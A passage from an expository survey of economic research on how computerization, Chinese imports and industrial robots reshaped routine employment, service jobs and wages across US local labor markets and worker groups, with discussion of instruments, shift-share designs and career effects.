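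Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing, so the index compares the routine score with the product of the other two. As a result, a job that scored twice as high as the clerk's on all three scales would get a lower index, even though the balance of its tasks was the same. Scores near zero also have a large effect. If the clerk's manual score were 0.1 instead of 1, the index would rise from 1.39 to 3.69. To limit this effect, the economists raised the lowest 5 percent of manual scores to the level of the fifth percentile, and did much the same for abstract scores.

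The exact values matter less than they might because Autor and Dorn next used them only to sort occupations into two groups. They ranked occupations by the index and classified as routine the highest-ranked ones that together employed a third of American workers in 1980. A zone's *routine employment share* is the fraction of its workers in these occupations.

The average share in 1980 was therefore 33 percent. *Untangling Trade and Technology* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2015), which uses the same measure and weights zones by population, reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles in 1980. The gap shrank to 4.0 points in 1990 and 3.3 points in 2000.

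A zone's routine share may be only temporarily high. Suppose a local factory has a good year in 1979 and hires hundreds of assemblers. When orders return to normal, the assemblers lose their jobs and some of them go to work in restaurants. A comparison of zones would then show a shift from routine work to service work that falling computer prices did not cause.

To deal with this, Autor and Dorn used an instrument, a variable that predicts the routine share but should have no other connection to what happened later. They multiplied each industry's share of a zone's employment in 1950 by the share of that industry's jobs that were routine, then added up the results. Suppose 60 percent of insurance jobs and 10 percent of farm jobs were routine in 1950. A zone with half its workers in insurance and half in farming has a predicted routine share of 35 percent (30 + 5). With a fifth in insurance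 and the rest in farming, the prediction is 20 percent (12 + 8). The routine share for each industry is calculated from all states except the zone's own, which keeps local peculiarities out of the prediction.

The regression then uses only the part of a zone's routine share that its 1950 industries predict. The relationship between the predicted and actual shares weakened over time but was still substantial decades later. A 1-point difference in the predicted share went with a difference of nearly 1 point in the actual share in 1950 and 0.27 points in 2000.

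### What happened in routine-heavy zones

Autor and Dorn first checked whether routine-heavy zones bought more computers. They counted personal computers per employee using a private survey of firms' equipment, and adjusted for industry and establishment size so that a city would not rank high merely because it had many banks. Zones with a higher routine share adopted computers substantially faster, and the share of their workers in routine occupations fell more. These results support the first steps of the argument by adding evidence of actual purchases to the routine share, which measures only how much work computers could do in a place.

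The main test is whether service jobs grew more among workers with at most a high school education in zones with a higher routine share. With a full set of controls, the coefficient on the routine share is 0.111 by ordinary regression and 0.149 with the 1950 instrument. The first figure means that if a zone's routine share was 10 points higher at the start of a decade, the fraction of its less educated workers in service jobs grew by an extra 1.1 points over the decade. Actual differences among zones were smaller than 10 points, so the gap in growth between high-routine and low-routine zones was about 0.8 points a decade, compared with average growth of 2.9 points.

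Using the instrument increased the estimate, which suggests that short-lived differences among zones had made the relationship look weaker than it was. If temporary local booms had produced the original estimate, the instrument could have shrunk it.

Autor and Dorn found the opposite pattern between 1950 and 1970, when service jobs grew more slowly in routine-heavy zones. If some permanent feature of these places favored restaurants and cleaning firms, service jobs should have grown faster there in that period too. The slower growth also fits the history of office work, since clerical employment was still expanding then and could absorb people who might otherwise have gone into services.

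Pay also followed the model in that earnings in routine-heavy zones grew more at both the bottom and the top of the scale. But clerical pay rose there too while clerical employment fell, which a drop in demand for routine work would not produce by itself. Graduates moved into these zones, as the model predicts for people who can move to where pay is rising. The working-age population as a whole hardly responded, so most of the adjustment was among people who stayed in the area.

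These results largely avoid the problem with occupation codes that weakens the national evidence on service jobs. The new codes applied everywhere, so they raised the measured share of service jobs in both routine-heavy and other zones, and most of the error cancels when the zones are compared. The recoding would bias the comparison only if it affected the two kinds of zone differently.

The objection that less educated workers were a shrinking group also applies to comparisons of local labor markets. If education levels rose faster in routine-heavy zones, some of the estimated growth in service jobs would appear only because the group shrank.

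### Rival explanations for the growth of service jobs

Service jobs could have multiplied in routine-heavy zones for reasons unrelated to computers. Autor and Dorn collected local data on the main candidates:

| Rival explanation | Why it might add service jobs | What they measured in each zone |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | More people are available for low-paid service work | Immigrants relative to residents without a college education |
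| Aging | Older people buy more care and household help | Residents aged 65 or over |
| Women's employment | Busy households buy meals and cleaning | Women in work |
| Weak demand for factory labor | Laid-off workers take what they can get | Manufacturing employment and unemployment |
| Minimum wage | A lower real minimum makes low-paid workers cheaper | Workers whose pay was below the coming minimum |
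| Offshoring | Firms move middle-paid work abroad | How easily local jobs could move |
| Richer professionals | High earners spend more on services | Growth in top wages and graduates' working hours |

The regressions that produced the coefficients of 0.111 and 0.149 already control for immigration, aging, women's employment, local slack and the minimum wage, so these factors do not account for the link between routine work and service jobs, at least as these data measure them. Autor and Dorn examined offshoring and the spending of richer households separately. Some of the rival explanations helped to predict where service jobs grew, but the routine share remained the main predictor.

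However, the controls mostly describe a zone at the start of each decade. For example, they account for immigrants who already lived in a city in 1980, but only indirectly for those who arrived by 1990. Many routine-heavy zones were large cities, which attracted both immigrants and affluent professionals in these years, so the controls can only partly account for the effects of these arrivals.

### Computers and Chinese imports on the same map

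Imports from China are the most serious alternative explanation for the loss of middle-paid factory jobs. China's share of American spending on goods rose from 0.2 percent in 1987 to 4.8 percent in 2007, when computers were also spreading. Autor, Dorn and the trade economist Gordon Hanson therefore included both imports and computerization in one regression, using the same 722 zones.

They measured exposure to computerization by the routine employment share, with the 1950 instrument. For imports, they divided up the national increase in each industry according to where its workers were:

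$$\text{Import exposure}_j = \sum_i \frac{L_{ij}}{L_i} \times \frac{\Delta M_i}{L_j}$$

Here $L_{ij}$ is employment in industry *i* in zone *j*, $L_i$ is the industry's national employment, $L_j$ is total employment in the zone, and $\Delta M_i$ is the growth in Chinese imports that compete with the industry. Suppose these imports grow by \$1 billion for furniture, and a zone with 50,000 workers has 5 percent of the country's furniture workers. The zone's share of the growth is \$50 million, or \$1,000 per worker. Exposure in Providence, Rhode Island, an old manufacturing center, rose by \$2,330 per worker in the 1990s and another \$3,490 between 2000 and 2007. In New Orleans it rose by \$170 and \$490 over the same periods.

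Americans may also import more furniture because they want more of it, which would help domestic furniture makers too. To isolate the part of the increase that came from China's growing competitiveness, the economists used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries as an instrument. If Chinese furniture sales surge in Germany, Japan and Australia as well as in the United States, the cause is probably in China. The economists also controlled for the size of each zone's manufacturing sector, so the estimates mainly compare places with similar amounts of manufacturing but different products.

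Exposure to computers and exposure to imports overlap much less across American places than routine work and offshorability did across European occupations. Autor, Dorn and Hanson, in *The Geography of Trade and Technology Shocks in the United States* (2013), mapped both kinds of exposure and found that 9 percent of zones were in the top quarter for both. The figure would be about 6 percent if the two were unrelated and 25 percent if they coincided perfectly. Weighted by population, the correlation between them was −0.02 for the 1990s and 0.01 for 2000 to 2007.

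The correlation is near zero because routine work and Chinese import competition tend to be concentrated in different places. Routine work is common in capital-intensive manufacturing around the Great Lakes and in the Southeast. It is also common in banking, insurance and finance offices, so New York, Chicago and Dallas rank high. Chinese competition hit labor-intensive products such as furniture, toys, clothing and shoes, whose makers cluster in states such as Tennessee, Mississippi and North Carolina. The near-zero figures weight zones by population, so they reflect the places where most Americans live rather than the typical zone. Without the weights, the correlation is higher, at 0.21 in 1990 and 0.31 in 2000, because sparsely populated rural zones have little of either kind of exposure.

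The limited overlap makes it easier to estimate the separate effects of trade and technology, but it does not prove that the two are independent. As Autor and colleagues note, a multinational company may weigh automating a plant against moving it abroad.

### Why imports cut employment and computers changed its mix

Between 1990 and 2007, each extra \$1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age adults with a job by 0.83 percentage points. About three-quarters of the fall came from people leaving the labor force and the rest from higher unemployment. The share fell by 1.21 points among people with no more than a high school education and by 0.53 points among people with at least a year of college. The estimated effect of the routine share on overall employment is also negative but not statistically significant.

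The differences become clearer when employment is split by sector and type of task. The table gives the difference in employment change per decade between a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure and one at the 25th, in percentage points of the working-age population. The estimates for computers use separate routine shares for manufacturing and for the rest of the economy.

| Main task of the job | Computers: manufacturing | Computers: other sectors | Imports: manufacturing | Imports: other sectors |
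|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | +0.11 | +0.64 | −0.22 | +0.07 |
| Routine | −0.15 | −0.59 | −0.32 | −0.10 |
| Manual | +0.11 | +0.24 | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| All jobs | +0.08 | +0.29 | −0.56 | −0.22 |

In the computer columns, routine jobs fall and the other two groups grow. Imports reduce all three groups in manufacturing. A company that computerizes its invoicing needs fewer clerks but still has products to sell, and it may hire analysts or salespeople to use the better information. A furniture company that loses its customers to a Chinese competitor needs fewer carpenters, managers, designers and bookkeepers. Only about half of the manufacturing jobs lost to imports were production jobs.

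Imports also hurt people who never worked in a factory. When a plant closes, its former workers eat out less and put off home repairs, so restaurants and builders cut staff. This drop in spending probably explains the 0.19-point loss of manual jobs outside manufacturing.

The contrast is less certain than the table suggests, because the computer estimates are imprecise. Of the figures in the first two columns, only the 0.59-point fall in routine jobs is statistically different from zero, and only at the 10 percent level. When the economists used a single routine share for each zone, they estimated that computers reduced overall employment by about 0.8 points a decade between the same two percentiles, almost as much as the 0.9 points for imports. The margin of error for computers runs from a loss of roughly 2.6 points to a gain of 1. Autor and colleagues describe the effect of computerization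 on total employment as neutral, but it would be more exact to say that they did not detect an effect and cannot rule out a loss as large as the one from trade.

The estimates by occupation raise a similar doubt. With the single routine share, routine jobs fell by 0.36 points for each point of exposure, while abstract jobs rose by 0.15 and manual jobs by 0.01, so the gains offset less than half of the loss. The routine coefficient implies a fall about 1.3 points larger per decade at the 75th percentile of exposure than at the 25th, but the paper's text gives 1.8. Manual jobs barely grew, which fits poorly with the earlier finding on services. This may be partly because the manual group here also includes farmers, mechanics and building trades workers, and because the comparison leaves out the 1980s.

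Women bore most of any overall job loss. Routine jobs declined for both sexes in routine-heavy zones, but men gained about as many abstract jobs as they lost routine ones. Women made no gains in either of the other job groups, and their employment rate fell by 1.8 points a decade in the more exposed zone relative to the less exposed one. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which displaced workers move smoothly to other tasks. It also differs from the national trend in earlier decades, when women moved into interactive work in large numbers.

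### From the factory to the office

Estimates by decade show that computers affected factories first and offices later. The coefficients below give the change in routine employment, in percentage points of the working-age population per decade, for each extra point of routine share in the sector.

| Routine jobs | 1980s | 1990s | 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production jobs in manufacturing | −0.094 | −0.068 | +0.017 |
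| All routine jobs outside manufacturing | −0.077 | −0.183 | −0.282 |

By the 2000s, computers had no detectable further effect on production jobs in manufacturing, while their effect on routine jobs outside manufacturing had nearly quadrupled. Workers' average exposure to import competition more than doubled from the 1990s to the 2000s, after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. A factory worker who lost a job in 2004 was therefore more likely to have lost it to imports than to computers, while an office clerk was probably more likely to have lost one to computers.

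The decade-by-decade results also help answer Card and DiNardo's objection that inequality rose fastest before personal computers were common. Programmable equipment reached factories before most clerks had a computer on their desks, so a single date for the start of computerization is misleading.

The estimates stop in 2007, too early to capture the later effects of trade. A later review, *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025), describes how trade with China reshaped manufacturing communities over two decades.

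### Industrial robots

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) gives a different picture of automation. It studies industrial robots, which work without an operator and can be reprogrammed for several physical tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. This definition excludes cranes, which need an operator, and looms, which have only one purpose. The number of robots in the United States and western Europe quadrupled between 1993 and 2007, which added about one robot per thousand workers in the United States.

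The measure of each zone's exposure combines its mix of industries with the spread of robots in each one. Suppose an industry had 2 robots per thousand workers and added 6 more while its output grew by 50 percent. It would have needed 1 of those 6 to keep up with output, so the measure counts the other 5. If a fifth of a zone's workers are in that industry, it adds 1 robot per thousand workers to the zone's exposure.

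An American industry might buy robots because it is already in trouble, or because its unions have won higher wages. The two economists therefore used data on the spread of robots in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in adopting them, and used the 1970 census for each zone's mix of industries. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its experience might not resemble America's.

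One additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work in a zone by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, relative to a zone with no exposure to robots. That amounts to about six jobs lost per robot. The losses were largest in manufacturing and in routine physical work such as assembly, as the theory of routine-biased change predicts. But construction, retail and personal services also lost jobs, although in the goods-and-services model these sectors take in displaced workers.

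In this respect, robots seem more like Chinese imports than like computers. One likely reason is that robots are more concentrated. The car industry had 38 percent of all robots, and car plants dominate their towns, so when factory workers lose pay, spending in local shops also falls. Office computers spread across many employers in large, varied cities, where a displaced clerk has more places to look for work.

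Another possible reason is that robots were only slightly cheaper than the workers they replaced, which would have kept the productivity effect small. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no negative effects on jobs or wages from other information technology or from investment in general. This supports their view that displacement, rather than new equipment in itself, reduces jobs and wages. The finding does not settle whether computers harmed workers in routine-heavy zones, because investment in information technology includes upgrades to software that had already replaced people.

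The two studies may also conflict less than they appear to, because the estimate for computers is too imprecise to rule out an employment loss larger than the one from robots.

### What differences between places can establish

All of these studies estimate how much more one place changed than another, and such differences do not add up to a national effect. For example, multiplying the service-job coefficient of 0.111 by the average routine share of 33 percent gives 3.7 points of service growth a decade, more than the 2.9 points that occurred. Taken literally, this implies that service jobs would have declined in a zone with no routine work. No such zone exists, and the calculation assumes that computers had no effect common to all zones. If computers make goods cheaper, for instance, households everywhere have more to spend on services, and a comparison between zones cannot detect this.

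Some of the national effects of robots that local comparisons miss are favorable. When robots make a car cheaper to build, buyers in every state benefit, and shareholders everywhere receive part of the profit. When Acemoglu and Restrepo used their model to include these gains, the estimated employment loss fell from 0.39 to about 0.2 percentage points, the wage loss from 0.77 to 0.42 percent, and the number of jobs lost per robot from about six to 3.3. The local figures are estimated from data, whereas the national ones also depend on assumptions about trade between zones and how much money robots save.

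Migration can also hide or distort the effects of a local shock. If everyone who lost a job moved away at once, even a large shock would not show up in local employment rates. This is probably not a serious problem for the employment results, because the working-age population responded little to either computers or imports. It matters more for pay, because graduates moved into routine-heavy zones. A rise in pay at the top could partly reflect this change in who worked there rather than higher pay for the same person.

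The hardest question is whether the instruments are valid. The 1950 prediction, import exposure and robot exposure all combine a place's initial industries with something that varied among industries elsewhere. Economists call this a shift-share design, and they used it for many years before working out exactly when it is valid. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, take one condition from a 2020 paper by Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and co-authors, which is that a place's initial industries must be unrelated to other causes of later change, after allowing for the controls. Kirill Borusyak and co-authors set out an alternative in 2022, under which initial industries may be related to other causes as long as the shocks to industries are numerous and close to random.

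The 1950 instrument must rely on the first condition, because it uses only the amount of routine work in each industry and contains no shock. The condition requires that places with a lot of insurance and banking in 1950 had no other reason for service jobs to multiply after 1980. That is a strong assumption about cities such as New York and Chicago, which also saw finance boom and affluent residents return. The reversed sign before 1970 rules out a permanent advantage for service jobs in these places, but not a new change in large cities in the 1980s.

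The second condition is easier to defend for import exposure, since Chinese exports surged in many narrow industries for reasons that began in China. Zones that later faced heavy import competition had shown no unusual trend in manufacturing employment during the 1980s. However, the estimated effect on employment depends heavily on the instrument. Without it, \$1,000 of imports per worker is estimated to lower employment by 0.12 points instead of 0.83. Autor and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to swings in American demand, which move imports and employment in the same direction. The corresponding estimates for computers, −0.17 and −0.21, hardly differ.

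The robot study covers only 19 industries, and the car industry has more than a third of the robots, so a single event in that industry could strongly affect the results. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the results do not depend on the car industry and that exposed zones had no unusual trends between 1970 and 1990. They acknowledge that a shock common to rich countries could have led the same industries to install robots in both Europe and the United States while reducing American employment for another reason. They tested for several such shocks, including import competition, and concluded that these did not explain the job losses.

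Industry mix also affects the margins of error. Two furniture towns a thousand miles apart face the same Chinese competitors, so they provide less independent evidence than two towns with unrelated industries would. The trade and technology study allows for related errors among zones in the same state, but not among distant zones with similar industries, so its estimates may be less certain than reported.

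A comparison of zones also can't show what happened to particular people. In a zone where routine jobs decline and service jobs grow, former clerks may be working as cleaners. Or the clerks may have retired, and the cleaners may be young people who would have started out in an office a generation earlier.

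## Evidence from following workers and groups of workers

An occupation can shrink without anyone losing a job. Suppose an insurer employs 100 clerks, a tenth of them leave each year for other work or retirement, and the company hires 10 replacements. If it cuts hiring to 8 a year, the number of clerks gradually falls to 80, although no clerk is more likely to leave than before. The people affected are those who would otherwise have become clerks. If the insurer dismisses 20 clerks instead, the occupation ends up the same size, but the 20 may find better jobs, take worse ones or stop working.

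These cases look the same in statistics on occupations and places, so some economists have followed the same people for years. Others have compared groups, such as men in their twenties who did not go to college, at different dates.

### Leaving routine work or staying in it

In *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?*, Cortes (2016) used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has interviewed members of the same American families since 1968. A 2011 draft of the study used data from 1976 to 2007. In Cortes's model, as in the assignment model of Acemoglu and Autor, the most able workers do abstract work, the least able do manual work and those in between do routine work. When computers lower the pay for routine work, the most able routine workers should move up to abstract jobs and the least able should move down to manual ones, because these two groups have the most to gain from leaving.

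The panel data show this pattern of selection by ability. Cortes also found that the wage premium in routine occupations fell significantly, and that workers who left routine jobs had faster wage growth over long periods than those who stayed.

The falling premium is the more useful result for testing the theory, because an occupation's average pay also depends on who leaves it. Cortes observed the same people repeatedly, which made it possible to allow for lasting differences in ability and estimate how pay for routine work itself changed. It fell, as the theory predicts. The national wage curve could not show this decline.

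The faster wage growth of workers who left routine jobs is harder to interpret. Suppose one clerk becomes a manager and earns 40 percent more after ten years, while a colleague stays and earns 5 percent more. The colleague would not necessarily have gained 40 percent by leaving, because the clerk who left may have had an offer that the colleague would never have received. Comparing wages also leaves out anyone who left a routine job and never worked again.

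Boehm (2012) approached the selection problem by comparing the two groups of young Americans whom Deming later used to study social skills. The surveys had measured several kinds of ability before the participants chose an occupation, so Boehm could estimate how pay for the abilities suited to each kind of work had changed.

Pay for low-skill work rose strongly relative to pay for middle-skill work, but this does not explain why wages at the bottom of the distribution caught up with the middle. In an article published by LSE (2014), Boehm explains that workers change places in the distribution as their pay changes. Suppose a cleaner earns \$10 an hour and a clerk earns \$12, and then their wages swap. Each worker's pay has changed a lot, but the lower wage is still \$10 and the higher one \$12. National figures on wage inequality can therefore miss large gains and losses among workers. Boehm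 could not measure the added effect of people moving out of middle-skill occupations. Wages at the bottom also caught up only in the United States, whereas jobs polarized in many countries, so something other than technology may explain the American pattern.

### Which groups stopped doing routine work

Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2016), in *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, asked which Americans account for the decline in routine employment. They used the Current Population Survey to divide people aged 20 to 64 into 24 groups by age, sex and education. Their figures are shares of everyone in this age range, including people without jobs, so the figures can show movement out of work as well as between occupations.

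Routine employment may fall because the groups that usually do routine work become smaller, or because people in a given group become less likely to do it. If *w* is a group's share of the population and *π* is the fraction of the group in routine jobs, the group's contribution changes by

$$\Delta(wπ) = \Delta w \, π_0 + w_0 \, \Delta π + \Delta w \, \Delta π$$

where the subscript 0 marks values at the start. The first term is the effect of the group's size, the second is the effect of its likelihood of doing routine work, and the third is their interaction. Suppose a group shrinks from 25 to 20 percent of the population, and the fraction of its members in routine jobs falls from 60 to 40 percent. Its contribution falls from 15 to 8 percent of the population. Of the 7 points, size accounts for a fall of 3 and likelihood for a fall of 5, and the interaction adds back 1.

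The totals for all 24 groups, in percent of the population and percentage points, are as follows:

| Type of job | Period | Start | End | Change | Due to group sizes | Due to likelihood within groups | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine physical | 1979–2014 | 23.2 | 15.1 | −8.1 | −5.2 | −5.7 | +2.7 |
| Routine mental | 1989–2014 | 19.6 | 16.1 | −3.5 | +0.3 | −3.9 | +0.2 |
| Manual | 1979–2014 | 8.4 | 12.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | +6.6 | −0.8 |
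| Abstract | 1979–2014 | 21.5 | 28.2 | +6.7 | +9.7 | −2.9 | 0.0 |

About a third of the fall in routine employment came from changes in the population, mainly because fewer people had a high school education or less. Abstract jobs (last row) employed a growing share of Americans only because more people had college degrees and, to a lesser extent, because the population was older. People of a given age, sex and education became less likely to hold an abstract job.

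A few groups account for most of the decline in routine work. Men who had not finished high school and men under 50 with only a high school diploma together account for 94 percent of the fall in routine physical employment. Women under 50 with a high school diploma or some college account for 62 percent of the fall in the likelihood of doing routine mental work. For five of these groups, the next table shows how the percentage in each situation changed from 1979 to 2014 for men and from 1989 to 2014 for women.

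| Group | Routine physical | Routine mental | Manual | Abstract | Not working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 20–29, no high school diploma | −23.7 | +2.2 | +7.5 | −1.1 | +15.2 |
| Men 20–29, high school diploma | −26.4 | +5.2 | +7.8 | −3.8 | +17.2 |
| Men 30–49, high school diploma | −10.7 | +0.6 | +5.3 | −8.4 | +13.1 |
| Women 20–29, high school diploma | −4.4 | −9.9 | +7.1 | −2.6 | +9.8 |
| Women 20–29, some college | −1.2 | −12.3 | +9.9 | −4.4 | +8.0 |

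On average, none of these groups moved up into abstract work. Among the younger men, the share not working rose about twice as much as the share in manual jobs. Women with some college were somewhat more likely to end up in manual jobs than out of work. These outcomes are much worse than the 2003 model allows, since everyone in that model has a job. They also qualify the goods-and-services model, in which displaced workers move into services.

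Cortes and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the groups most responsible for the decline in routine employment had kept their original likelihood of holding each type of job or not working. Manual employment would have risen by 0.85 percentage points between 1979 and 2014 instead of 3.85, and the share of people not working would have risen by 0.24 points between 1989 and 2014 instead of 3.14. The calculation shows that the same groups drove the decline in routine employment and both of these increases, but not that the decline caused the increases.

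The tables compare generations rather than individual careers. A man aged 25 in 1979 was 60 in 2014, so different men made up the youngest group by then. The people within a group may also have changed in ways the survey does not record. As education spread, the share of the population who were men without a high school diploma fell from 10.7 to 4.5 percent, and those who left school early in later years may have had more trouble finding any job. Some of the rise in the share not working could reflect this change in the group's makeup.

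### The jobs people never entered

Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014), in *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, linked individuals' answers across successive rounds of the Current Population Survey to estimate how often people moved between routine jobs, other jobs, unemployment and being outside the labor force. They wanted to find out whether routine employment fell because workers left routine jobs or because fewer entered them.

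In the later version of the study, Cortes, Nekarda and colleagues report that lower rates of movement into routine jobs, from unemployment and from outside the labor force, primarily account for the decline in routine employment. Changes in the age and education of the population explain relatively little of this. Changes among young people mattered most. Reduced entry into routine jobs also accounts for a substantial part of the rise in the number of people outside the labor force.

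Much of the decline therefore resembles the case of the insurer that hires fewer clerks. A study of displaced workers would leave out many of the people affected, because they had no routine job to lose. It would also leave out unemployed people who had once held a routine job but could not find another.

*Disappearing Routine Jobs* uses a model to estimate how much of these changes automation could explain. It extends the goods-and-services model by letting people choose whether to work. People know how much they value staying at home but not how good they will be at routine work, so they compare that value with their expected pay. Automation lowers routine pay and therefore expected pay, so some people stop looking for work. Those who still work become more likely to choose manual jobs.

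These two responses limit each other. When people leave the workforce, routine labor becomes scarcer, which supports its pay and reduces the number who need to switch to manual work. A version of the model that explains a large rise in manual employment therefore explains less of the rise in people not working, and vice versa. Cortes and colleagues conclude that automation alone accounts for a relatively small part of the combined changes, even though they assumed that machines and routine workers were perfect substitutes, an assumption that maximizes the effect on routine employment. The conclusion depends on the model, but it is a reason not to attribute every lost routine job to automation. The model leaves out other causes, such as changes in policy and in the supply of skilled workers.

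### Recessions and routine jobs

In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2012), Jaimovich and Siu found that most of the decline in routine employment happened during recessions. They linked this to the slow return of jobs after recent recessions, when output recovered well before employment did. They argued that recent recoveries, unlike earlier ones, did not bring back many of the routine jobs lost in the recession.

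It makes economic sense for routine jobs to disappear during recessions. An employer may know for years that software could do part of its clerks' work but put off reorganizing the office while business is good. When sales fall, reorganizing disrupts less business, and when sales recover, the employer may have no reason to rehire. The figures in *Disappearing Routine Jobs* roughly fit this account. Routine employment fell from 37.6 to 31.7 percent of the working-age population between 1999 and 2009, a period with two recessions. It then slipped to 31.2 percent by 2014 instead of recovering.

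However, routine jobs could disappear in recessions even if computers played no part. Households postpone buying cars and houses when they are worried about money, so factories and building firms cut many jobs. Broad occupational groupings usually count construction and transport jobs as routine physical work, although driving was one of the standard examples of nonroutine work in 2003. The recession that began in 2007 followed a housing boom, which builders could not expect to return, and factories in the 2000s also faced growing competition from China. Either the end of the boom or this competition could have kept employment low after the recession.

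Separate figures for the two kinds of routine work give some support to both sides. During the recovery, between 2009 and 2014, routine physical employment rose from 14.8 to 15.1 percent of the population, while routine mental employment fell from 16.9 to 16.1 percent. A housing collapse is a less obvious explanation for the decline in office work. Recessions probably affected when employers cut routine jobs, but the timing alone is not enough to tell how many they would have cut without a recession.

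### Measuring task displacement for 500 groups

The studies of entry and exit concern employment. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo examined whether the groups that lost the most tasks to automation also fell behind in wages. Autor reproduces the main results in his 2026 slides and raises several questions about them.

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the United States. They could not observe the tasks that each group lost, so they inferred the losses from where the group worked and from labor's share of income in each industry:

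$$\text{Displacement}_g = \sum_i ω_{gi} \times \frac{ω^R_{gi}}{ω^R_i} \times a_i$$

Here $ω_{gi}$ is the share of group *g*'s wages that it earned in industry *i*. The fraction is the share of the group's wages in that industry that came from routine jobs, $ω^R_{gi}$, divided by the same share for all of the industry's workers, $ω^R_i$. $a_i$ is the percentage fall in the industry's labor share attributed to automation.

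Suppose a group earns 40 percent of its wages in car making and 60 percent in retail. In car making, routine jobs provide 60 percent of the group's pay and 40 percent of all workers' pay, and automation has lowered the labor share by 20 percent. The group's displacement from car making is then 0.4 × (60/40) × 20, or 12 percent. If routine jobs in retail provide the same share of the group's pay as of all workers' pay, and the labor share there fell by 5 percent, retail adds 0.6 × 1 × 5, or 3 percent, for a total displacement of 15 percent.

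The measure assumes that only routine tasks can be automated, and that all groups in an industry lose their routine tasks at the same rate. It therefore assumes the theory's main claim about which tasks machines take over, and the study can test only whether the resulting task losses correlate with wages.

Wage growth was closely related to task losses across groups of workers. Between 1980 and 2016, some groups lost about a quarter of their tasks and others lost almost none, with particularly large losses in the middle of the wage scale. Groups that lost 10 percentage points more of their tasks had real wage growth about 16.5 log points lower. Real wages fell by 12 percent among the most exposed fifth of workers and rose by about 26 percent among the least exposed groups. The relationship also appears among groups with the same level of education, so the wage gap between graduates and others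 does not fully explain it.

Acemoglu and Restrepo then adjusted for education, sex and the growth of the industries where each group worked. They attribute 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the differences between the groups' average wages to the displacement of workers who specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. The figure does not cover inequality among people of the same age, sex and education, which makes up much of all wage inequality.

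As a check, the two economists compared the same measure with wage growth from 1950 to 1980, before most of the automation took place. The slope was −0.28, with a standard error of the same size, against −1.65 after 1980. Wages in all groups grew by about 50 percent in the earlier period. These results rule out the idea that the exposed groups had always been falling behind, but not other changes that began around 1980 and affected the same workers, such as the weakening of unions.

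### How much depends on labor shares and the model

An industry's labor share can fall for reasons other than automation. If a few firms come to dominate a market and raise their prices, profits grow relative to wages even if no machine has replaced a worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore estimated how much of each fall could be predicted from the adoption of robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery. These three account for 45 percent of the differences among industries in how much the labor share fell, and offshoring accounts for 2 percent. The link with automation did not weaken when they controlled for import competition, unionization, price markups and the concentration of sales.

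Using the whole fall in the labor share instead of the predicted part gives almost the same ranking of the 500 groups, with an *R*² of 0.95 between the two measures. This is because the groups differ mainly in where they worked and how much routine work they did in 1980, and both measures use the same information on this. Wage data therefore cannot reveal much about which measure is better. The labor-share data also start in 1987, so they cannot show which industries were automating in the early 1980s, when wage inequality rose fastest.

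Even when automation causes the entire fall in the labor share, that fall need not equal the share of tasks workers lose. The two are equal if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5 and machines do the work 30 percent more cheaply, the equations imply that the labor share falls by only 85 percent as much as the share of tasks people perform, because the economy spends less on tasks that become cheaper.

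The regression compares groups with one another, so a full model is needed to calculate how automation affected everyone's wages, including those of workers who had to compete with the displaced. In the model, task displacement raises the college wage premium by 21 percent, about 80 percent of the observed increase, and the premium for postgraduate education by 22 percent, about 55 percent of the observed increase. It does not account for much of the wage growth among the most highly educated. Average real wages rise by 5.2 percent in the model, compared with an actual rise of 29 percent, about two-thirds of which came from a more educated workforce. Other kinds of technological change must also have raised wages, even if they did less to widen wage gaps between groups.

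Autor asks whether narrow demographic groups could plausibly differ as much in the tasks that suit them as the results require. He also notes that many of the groups that did badly have become much smaller. If demand stays the same, a smaller group should earn higher pay, which would make its losses more striking. But its remaining members may be less productive than its earlier ones, and then the group's average wage would fall even if no individual's wage did. Autor also asks, "Does this work too well?" A single measure that accounts for most of the differences may also be capturing the effects of other changes since 1980.

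### Careers that begin in routine jobs

Automating a job can also affect the pay of people who would later have left it for a better one. A payroll clerk may learn enough about a company to become a manager. If automation removes that path to promotion, neither the clerk's current wage nor a group's average wage will reflect the loss.

Brookings' *Robotization and Occupational Mobility* describes "career value," the present value of the lifetime earnings a worker can expect given their occupation and local labor market. Between 2000 and 2015, Americans became less likely to change occupation, and moves to better-paid occupations fell more than moves to worse-paid ones. Knowledge at Wharton's *Automation Doesn't Just Cut Jobs, It Slows Career Progression* reports from the same research that higher wages added about \$16,100 to expected lifetime earnings between 2000 and 2016, while weaker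 career progression took away almost \$12,500. The researchers found that automation slows career progression, which one of them, Pinar Yildirim, compares to a missing middle rung of the career ladder. The local robot study measured current jobs and wages, so it could not detect such a loss.

Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, studies the same problem at the start of working life, using a large set of LinkedIn profiles from Revelio Labs. The profiles show that young workers quickly move to better-paid and less routine occupations in their first ten years of work. Gaur uses these moves to estimate how well experience in one occupation prepares people for another, such as a financial analyst's experience for managing a finance department. Gaur then uses the estimates in a model where young people choose a first job partly for what it will teach them, and firms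 decide what to automate.

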